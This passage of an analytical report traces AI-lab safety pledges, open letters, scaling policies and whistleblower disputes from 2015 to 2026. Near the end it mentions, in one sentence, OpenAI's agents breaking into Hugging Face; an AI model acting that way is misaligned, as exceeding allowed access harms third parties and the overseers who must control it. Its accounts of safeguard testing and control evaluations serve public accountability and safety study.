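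The staff revolt explains this rule much better than anything signed at Asilomar. Google's employees made a specific demand when the company needed to keep them, and it responded specifically to that demand. Asilomar may have helped a little by making the subject familiar to Google's research leaders.

In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed an internal letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations, Time later reported. In February 2025 Google removed its list of applications it would not pursue, including the passage on weapons, which had been in place for less than seven years.

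Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the new principles in a blog post. They cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Both men had spoken at the Puerto Rico meeting ten years before.

Google's decision doesn't by itself violate the 2018 pledge, which covers weapons that select and attack people without human control. Google's rule had covered weapons in general, and DeepMind is not known to have built an autonomous weapon. Google also said it would continue to respect international law and human rights. But it removed a specific restriction when a rival could have taken any military contract it refused, and Hassabis, who had signed the principles and the pledge, publicly defended the new policy. One would expect competition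 to weaken a voluntary rule, and Google cited it as part of the background to the change.

Anthropic, by contrast, showed restraint in 2026. In February the US Department of War gave the company an ultimatum over two limits on military use of its models, one of which ruled out fully autonomous weapons, the subject of principle 18. Anthropic refused to drop the limits, at the risk of losing government business. But Amodei's stated reason was that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons, and he didn't rule them out for the future. Tegmark, whose institute had organised the principles, said that people's safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked legislators to write the limits into law, according to the Future of Life Institute.

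Governments have been slow to act on autonomous weapons. In September 2026, more than eleven years after the first letter, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York were still calling on states to begin negotiating a treaty, the Future of Life Institute reported.

### A vocabulary for later rules

Defenders of the principles can reply that nobody should expect a list of aspirations to stop an arms race. On this view, the principles gave companies and legislators shared terms, and binding rules could come later. The Future of Life Institute itself describes the principles as "formative to many subsequent AI ethics and governance efforts".

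In April 2018 Kevin Kiley, a member of the California State Assembly, introduced a resolution supporting the 23 Asilomar Principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. It had 73 sponsors and passed its final vote on 30 August, according to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018). Nobody in either house voted against it.

The resolution names the Asilomar Principles, so the link between them is certain. The signatures also helped, because a politician with no technical background could point to them as proof that the subject was respectable. Kiley told Government Technology that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed, and said he had used the resolution to begin a dialogue with other legislators and "put some of these issues on people's radar".

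The resolution created no duties, though, as the institute conceded when it celebrated the vote. Five years later another Assembly member proposed an almost identical text. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023) recommended it as a useful framework but noted that the principles weren't legally binding. The analysis also quoted the statement on extinction risk, which had appeared six weeks earlier, so one cross-lab statement had helped revive interest in another. The Assembly approved the resolution by 74 votes to 0 in August 2023. The last action listed in Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) is the resolution's subsequent referral to a Senate committee.

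Influence on later laws is harder to establish. Terms such as "value alignment" and "recursive self-improvement" now appear in company policies and debates about regulation, but researchers used the ideas before 2017. The 2015 agenda discussed how to align a machine's values with people's and cited 1960s work on self-improving machines. OpenAI's founders wrote of benefiting humanity as a whole in 2015, more than a year before principle 23 said that superintelligence should benefit all humanity. To show that Asilomar shaped a particular law, someone would need drafts or testimony from the people who wrote it.

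Legislators agreed on the language of the 2023 resolution much more easily than on bills that imposed duties. The committee's analysis listed no company or campaign group as supporting or opposing the resolution. It also listed four other AI bills from that year, each of which would have required some action, such as making an inventory of the automated systems that state agencies use. By the July hearing, committees had held back two of them and a third had become a two-year bill.

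## The 2023 statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It read, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." At Asilomar, researchers had worked through competing versions of 23 principles, and some signed with reservations. A single sentence gave people much less to object to, but its signers didn't ask anyone in particular to act.

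David Krueger, then a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, initiated the statement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said many people had been "silently speaking among each other" about the danger, Cheddar reported. The centre confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, a sensible precaution because pranksters had added Xi Jinping's name to another open letter about AI two months earlier.

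Besides the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the signers included many of the people who had built those labs' best-known systems. Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman signed from OpenAI, and David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, signed from Google DeepMind. TIME noted that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and James Manyika, a vice president at Google, had also signed. So had Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who had signed the 2015 letter as well. The chief executives of Microsoft and Google, Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai, who controlled much of the money behind OpenAI and DeepMind, did not sign.

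TechNode (2023) identified three signers from China: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zhang had been president of the search company Baidu, but all three were academics when they signed, so they couldn't promise anything on behalf of a Chinese lab.

Meta's leaders, including its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, did not sign the statement, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon either.

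### The letter that asked for a pause

In its open letter of 22 March 2023, which carried a false signature, the Future of Life Institute asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the request didn't cover AI research in general or products already on the market.

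The letter didn't explain how anyone could verify a pause, and almost none of the people who could order a pause signed it. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, a co-founder of the institute, was one of the few signers from a leading lab. Cheddar reported that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google rejected the idea of a pause. Ten weeks later, senior people at all three companies signed the statement on extinction risk. They probably hadn't changed their minds about the danger in that time. Most likely, they were willing to acknowledge it but not to stop work because of it.

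No pause followed. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that executives were caught in a "race to the bottom", and that he hadn't expected the letter to stop them. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter, and nothing suggests that he changed OpenAI's plans because of it. Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signer, had incorporated an AI company, xAI, about two weeks before it appeared.

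By September the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). The institute listed events since the letter appeared, including hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a tougher draft of the EU's AI law, but didn't show that the letter had caused any of them. ChatGPT had come out only four months before the letter, and politicians had plenty of other reasons to pay attention.

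For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signers what they had wanted. To Struckman and Kupiec, the obvious puzzle was why experts would sign a request that the labs were bound to refuse. They emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses, along with nearly all the early signers from MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews.

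Almost none of these people had much hope of a pause when they signed. Most didn't expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter, and worried more about misinformation, fraud or lost jobs. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi said he "disagreed with almost every line" but valued a public statement that AI was too important to leave to the market. Others wanted to prompt regulators to act. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that regulators, not a thousand signatures, would make a difference.

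Some signers hoped to help the developers. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, thought a pause was unlikely partly because the companies didn't trust one another to stop. Both described the coordination problem that the 2026 signers would raise with the US government.

The study is small, and people with strong feelings were probably more likely to answer, but it gives some reason to doubt that a signature is more informative when the text demands more. The pause letter made a specific demand, but many people signed it to express general alarm. A professor can do that at little risk, but an executive would have found it much harder because reporters would soon have asked when the pause would start.

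### Governments had already called in the labs

The list of what companies did after 30 May 2023 looks less impressive given what had happened in the preceding four weeks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 May 2023 | The White House meets the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google |
| 24 May 2023 | The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, meets Altman, Hassabis and Amodei |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the statement |
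| 7 June 2023 | Britain announces a summit on AI safety |
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI promises a fifth of its computing power to alignment |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| 26 July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the Frontier Model Forum |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first safety framework |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park |
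| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies make safety commitments at a summit in Seoul |

At the 4 May meeting, Vice President Kamala Harris told the chief executives that they had a responsibility to make their products safe. Sunak and the lab heads met in Downing Street six days before the statement, and the British government's account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. Altman had already asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and Microsoft had backed the idea, as Fortune (2023) reported on 26 May. Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues at several labs had just published a paper calling for developers and outside auditors to test for extreme risks.

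The talks and some of the main ideas behind the later promises came before the statement. The statement might still have affected how much the companies promised, but evidence of that would have to come from the promises themselves.

### The White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to test their models before release by having people try to make them misbehave (red-teaming), to protect their models from theft and to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images. The promises applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, so none of the companies had to withdraw a product.

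Government pressure explains which companies made these commitments better than the statement does. The White House asked all seven, and a company can easily ignore an open letter but will find it awkward to refuse the president. Amazon and Meta, whose leaders had not signed the statement, joined in the first round, which one would not expect if the statement had produced the commitments.

Four companies announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared standards, five days after the White House commitments. All four employed signatories of the statement, but one of the commitments more directly explains the forum's creation, since it was to set up or join a forum for sharing safety information. That autumn the forum's members and several philanthropists announced a research fund of just over $10 million, a small sum for companies of that size. Amazon and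 Meta joined the forum in May 2024.

### OpenAI's fifth

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI. Sutskever, who had signed the statement five weeks earlier, led the new team with Jan Leike. In the announcement, OpenAI warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction.

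Chips were an AI lab's scarcest resource, so OpenAI's promise came closer than any other company's action that summer to showing commitment through a real sacrifice. But the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had "so far", so the team's share would have shrunk as the total grew. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 1,000 units two years later. The team's 20 units would have fallen from a fifth of the total to 2% without OpenAI breaking its promise. OpenAI also didn't make clear how much of the fifth the team would get in any one year.

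Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips and that it had received nowhere near the promised 20%.

Sutskever made this promise after signing the statement, but he had been worried about AI since at least 2015 and might well have started the team without the statement. The promise lasted less than eleven months. During that time, OpenAI was selling ChatGPT to the public and needed the same chips to run it.

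### The first safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic would need better protection against misuse and theft before going further. The company accepted that this would require it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer.

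OpenAI published a framework three months later and Google DeepMind eight months later. Anthropic (2026) says that its own policy encouraged them to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive explains how such pressure can work (Amodei, 2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practices.

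Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but it is plausible because the labs compete for the same researchers. In this account, the statement played a smaller, indirect role. If the signatures showed employers how many of those researchers worried about extinction, a safety framework would have looked more useful for hiring.

Governments also put pressure on AI companies. Before the Bletchley summit, Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies, and the signers' companies did so, as did Meta and Amazon. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit, where companies promised to write such frameworks.

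### Leaders who quoted the sentence

The statement most clearly affected what heads of government said. The day after it appeared, Sunak acknowledged that reports comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war would concern people, and said his government was "looking very carefully" at the matter. A week later he announced the summit. On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the whole statement aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament and proposed an international panel to assess the risks of AI. Sunak also quoted it in a speech on 26 October, attributing it to hundreds of the world's leading experts.

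The source of these passages is clear. The signatories mattered as well, because a politician who raised the possibility of human extinction on his own authority would have risked ridicule. Most of the 2015 and 2017 signatures had never reached an audience like this.

But in the same speech Sunak told people not to lose sleep over the danger, and said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He announced an AI Safety Institute to test models, which gave the government expertise it had lacked. He might have called the summit even without the statement, since he had discussed existential threats with the lab heads before it appeared and also wanted to make Britain a centre of AI regulation after Brexit. The statement probably made it easier to build the summit around extreme risks.

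At Bletchley on 1 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The next day a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release. But Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading labs had yet to give the British institute access to their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic allowed pre-release tests later that year.

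### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were much more specific than the extinction statement. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese lab Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each company would set out the risks it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those limits.

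This was a promise of restraint from companies whose leaders had signed the extinction statement and from some, like Meta, whose leaders had not. But it let each company set its own limits and judge whether it had reached them.

Many companies kept the easier part of the promise. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund counted eleven companies besides Anthropic that had adopted frameworks by early 2026. But the Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026 that Z.ai still hadn't published one, and it told Mistral to publish a full framework too. Z.ai's chief executive had signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence while the framework his company had promised was still unpublished.

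### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check on any of these promises. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies that had joined by July 2024. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

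The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, with 13%. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps promote them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights has the model. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be right. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, Amazon and Google can have met only one each, and the other eleven companies met none. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%.

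A company could score zero without breaking its word. Labs have good reason not to publish details of their security, and for most of the commitments, the companies had never promised to publish evidence. Some of the scoring was generous. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them only because they didn't make models that produce either.

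The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence from the start of 2023, so a company could score points in July for something it was already doing in February. They recommend that companies report six months after making a promise, partly so that outsiders can see what the promise changed. Amodei notes that the White House returned to the problem of verification in its September 2026 accord on superintelligence, which favoured giving outside evaluators access to the labs.

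### Did the signers' companies do better?

Newer ratings cover a wider range of conduct. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were lowest for "existential safety", which concerns roughly the danger that the 2023 signers had in mind, and no company got better than a D+ in that category.

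The table sets both scores beside the leaders' record on the extinction statement, for the eight companies where that comparison is most useful.

| Company | Did senior leaders sign in 2023? | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety index, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 83% | C |
| Anthropic | Yes | 80% | C+ |
| Google | Yes | 77% | C |
| Microsoft | Yes | 73% | Not graded |
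| Amazon | No | 67% | Not graded |
| Meta | No | 67% | D+ |
| Inflection | Yes | 37% | Not graded |
| Stability AI | Yes | 37% | Not graded |

The four large companies with signers scored higher than Amazon and Meta on the White House commitments, but not by much. Microsoft met two more indicators than Meta, and OpenAI met five more. When Inflection and Stability AI are included, the signers' companies average 64%, slightly less than Amazon and Meta. By the time Wang and colleagues scored these two small companies, both had lost the chief executives who signed, and neither had a large policy department to write up what it did. Company size seems to explain the scores at least as well as whether a company had signers.

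The gap between Meta and the three leading labs is wider in the safety index. It could reflect sincere concern among the leaders who signed, but that concern would have existed without the statement. A gap that widened over time would be better evidence that the statement had an effect, but the gap most recently narrowed. Between the winter of 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept their overall grades, OpenAI slipped from C+ to C, and Meta rose from D to D+.

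Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that view. At least three of the seven reviewers are directly connected to the extinction statement. Krueger initiated it, and Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi signed it. Mistral complained that the index penalises companies that release open models. Four of the nine companies, including Mistral, didn't answer the institute's survey, which may also have lowered their scores.

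The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain dangers. This finding depends little on how the reviewers chose to assign grades. The four companies had promised in Seoul not to develop models whose risks they couldn't contain. They can argue that they still decide where the limit lies, but a promise to stop gives less assurance if a company can move the limit as its models approach it.

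### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's revision is the best documented, because the company published its reasons. On 24 February 2026 it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version that dropped its original commitment, in place for two years and five months, to pause whenever its safeguards fell short.

Anthropic's commitment was never quite as firm as many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, widened this exception to cover any rival that was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had got the impression that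 the promise was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Anthropic said it made the change partly because its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove it was high. Slower laboratory trials didn't settle the matter, and more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave the company an incentive not to admit that it had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

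The other reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic had kept the demanding part of its policy while compliance was manageable. In May 2025 it activated stronger protections against misuse for weapons, including filters that block dangerous answers, and it later described the cost as reasonable. It also reported its own small lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. Then it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where compliance might have been ruinous. This is what we would expect if promises last only while they are easy to keep.

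In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every lab's safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund were also unhappy at first, but came to think it was better to admit the problem than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. They noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing safeguard and had promised regular public reports on its models' risks. They worried that other companies would retreat from their own commitments without publishing such reports.

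Two promises to delay remain in the new policy. Both apply to models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that seem to have helped double the normal pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

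Anthropic's policy promises no delay in the case in between, a close race against rivals who are careless or whose safeguards Anthropic can't assess. The labs' own researchers fear this kind of race most. As in the assurance game, if every lab waits for strong evidence about the others, none will be the first to delay. That evidence would have to come from some kind of inspection, which neither the 2023 signers nor the companies in Seoul arranged.

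Anthropic is making good progress on some of its new goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards. Anthropic calls these goals public aims, not firm commitments, so missing the date would not have broken a promise.

The policy also lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks it should. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Amodei used this freedom on 30 November 2026, when he announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up.

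## The 2024 right-to-warn letter

Several other safety researchers had left OpenAI before Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike did in May 2024, and most had said little about their reasons. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise it. On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

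The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments and no duty to tell anyone else. Until governments can oversee the labs effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements keep those employees quiet. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers don't involve breaking the law.

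They asked every advanced AI company to make four commitments:

1. It won't ban criticism about risk, or punish critics through equity they have already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
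4. It won't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request goes furthest, since most employers would call such a disclosure a leak. But the signers accepted that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process if one exists. A company worried about leaks could therefore protect itself by granting the second request and creating such a process.

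### OpenAI's exit agreements

According to Piper's description, reprinted in Willison (2024), the agreement banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned and that was probably worth millions of dollars.

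OpenAI threatened to take away pay that departing staff already had unless they agreed to stay silent. In two cases that Piper examined, they had seven days to decide. Many companies instead offer departing staff extra money for silence, and someone who refuses is no worse off.

Altman said that OpenAI had never used the clause and that he hadn't known about it, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. Altman may not have read them closely. Even if OpenAI never enforced the clause, it could have done harm by keeping former employees quiet.

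Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left the company in April 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity. By his own account, this was at least 85% of his family's wealth. He kept the equity because OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story.

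### What the signers risked

| Employer and status | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 |
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 |

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign was a costly signal in Spence's sense. Suppose two departing employees each have $2 million at stake and think there is a 40% chance that OpenAI will carry out its threat. Refusing to sign then costs each of them $800,000 on average. An employee who badly wants to give a warning may accept that cost to speak freely, while one with little to say will sign and keep the money. Kokotajlo's choice is therefore good evidence that he was serious, though it doesn't show that he was right about the danger.

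But he took that risk before the letter existed. By 4 June OpenAI had told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested equity, so signing put much less of his money at risk. Before that, the threat had worked on Jacob Hilton, who signed the exit agreement when he left OpenAI in 2023 to avoid losing his equity. He said so in public only after the company released him, eleven days before the letter.

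The four signers who still worked at OpenAI had the most to lose, including their jobs and any unvested equity, but they reduced the risk by signing anonymously. Two former OpenAI employees also signed anonymously, even though the company had just promised not to take away former employees' equity. The two may have doubted the promise or feared for their prospects elsewhere in the industry.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab to give his name, so his signature is probably the letter's best evidence of conviction. He doesn't seem to have lost his job for taking that risk, since he was still at the company when he signed the 2026 statement. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter from outside the labs. Their reputations as leading AI researchers gave it credibility, but no lab could fire them for endorsing it.

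Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the group for accusing OpenAI of recklessness without giving many details. The criticism is fair, but the signers were asking for permission to give details. OpenAI had released people from promises not to criticise it, but they still had to keep its secrets.

Kokotajlo gave The New York Times one example, saying that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it ran with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied using the model and later confirmed it. Outsiders would probably not have learned of this lapse if he had accepted OpenAI's terms.

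### Freedom to criticise

Twelve days before the letter came out, OpenAI did most of what the first request asked. On 23 May 2024 it told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and never would, and it released most of them from their promises not to criticise it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The main exception was for agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Piper's first article had appeared six days earlier, and employees had been raising concerns with the company since then. Press exposure is therefore a much likelier cause of these changes than the letter.

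Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, though it hadn't tied them to vested equity. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said that the company had begun removing the terms on 1 June. That October, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that no such clause would stop people from raising safety concerns in public or from revealing that the clause existed. No other lab has made such a clear public promise. The letter may have encouraged Anthropic to put the promise in writing, but the company had begun removing the terms three days before the letter came out.

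Meta enforced such a clause in March 2025, when it persuaded an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir about the company. She had signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left in 2017. Her book was not a warning about AI, so the case falls outside the letter's first request. But a researcher leaving Meta's AI laboratory could reasonably conclude that the company is willing to enforce such agreements.

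### Reporting channels

OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for staff in March 2024, three months before the letter, and published its whistleblowing policy, the *Raising Concerns Policy*, that October. The policy covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology "could pose a risk of harm to our customers, third parties or society". This scope is much broader than illegal acts and addresses one of the signers' main complaints.

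The policy is weaker on independence. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that the reporting channels run through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint led to a dispute. The signers had wanted a process with a route to an outside organisation and anonymity that employees could verify for themselves, whereas staff who use a company-run hotline have to trust the company.

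Other labs have been slower to publish their whistleblowing policies. In 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit, ran a campaign asking them to, and it received a cease-and-desist letter from a company it didn't name, The Information reported. A scorecard on AIWI's *AI Companies* page covers OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral. All six had disclosed something about their policies, but only OpenAI had made its policy public. None reported outcomes, such as how many people had used the system and what happened to them.

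Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it planned to share more publicly soon. Its staff already had three main channels for reporting safety concerns, with confidentiality protections, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). In the institute's survey, xAI said it kept its policy private, and the Chinese lab Z.ai preferred not to answer, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

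A lab can easily publish a policy, so refusing to is a bad sign. But a published policy doesn't prove much. OpenAI has the most public rules of any lab, and it has also had the most public disputes over how it treats people who raise concerns.

### Dismissals

Silicon UK reported that OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for alleged leaks. On the day of the letter, Aschenbrenner said he had shared a safety document with three outside researchers after removing sensitive details, and that he had earlier annoyed managers by warning the board about poor security. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, discusses his account. OpenAI denied that his warnings had led to his dismissal.

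A similar dispute followed in 2026. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, while it investigated the Hugging Face breach. He said he was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, but was given no details and nothing in writing, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the company had accused her of reading an executive's email, in an inbox she had once needed for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove.

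OpenAI told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". OpenAI reportedly fired the three after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The researchers denied sharing confidential information with outsiders. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared and with whom.

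The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Disappearing messages could be a way to hide a leak or an ordinary privacy precaution. The problem is that OpenAI investigated the case, judged it and decided how much evidence to release. The kind of independent body the 2024 signers wanted could have examined the messages without publishing OpenAI's secrets.

Staff can also speak up without being punished and still achieve nothing. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives warning about security, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that testing had to move quickly for the models to come out on time. The 2024 signers had objected that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address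 these issues".

The engineer Devin Kim says his supervisor at xAI fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on safety. He sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). By then, Kim had become president of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement.

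| Lab | Bans on criticism | Whistleblowing policy public in 2025? | Disputed dismissals since the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lifted for most former staff, May 2024 | Yes | A safety executive in January 2026; three researchers that autumn |
| Anthropic | Removal began in June 2024; written promise that October | No | None known |
| Google DeepMind | No public promise known | No | None known |
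| Meta | Enforced one against an author in 2025 | No | None known over AI risk |
| xAI | No public promise known | No | One engineer, who is suing |

The safety executive in the table objected to a risky product launch at OpenAI a few weeks before the company fired her. OpenAI says it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues use her case to argue that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. Karl Koch, one of the three co-authors, founded AIWI and campaigns for stronger laws, but their argument is sound because an employer can usually give another reason for a firing and holds most of the records.

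### Whistleblower laws

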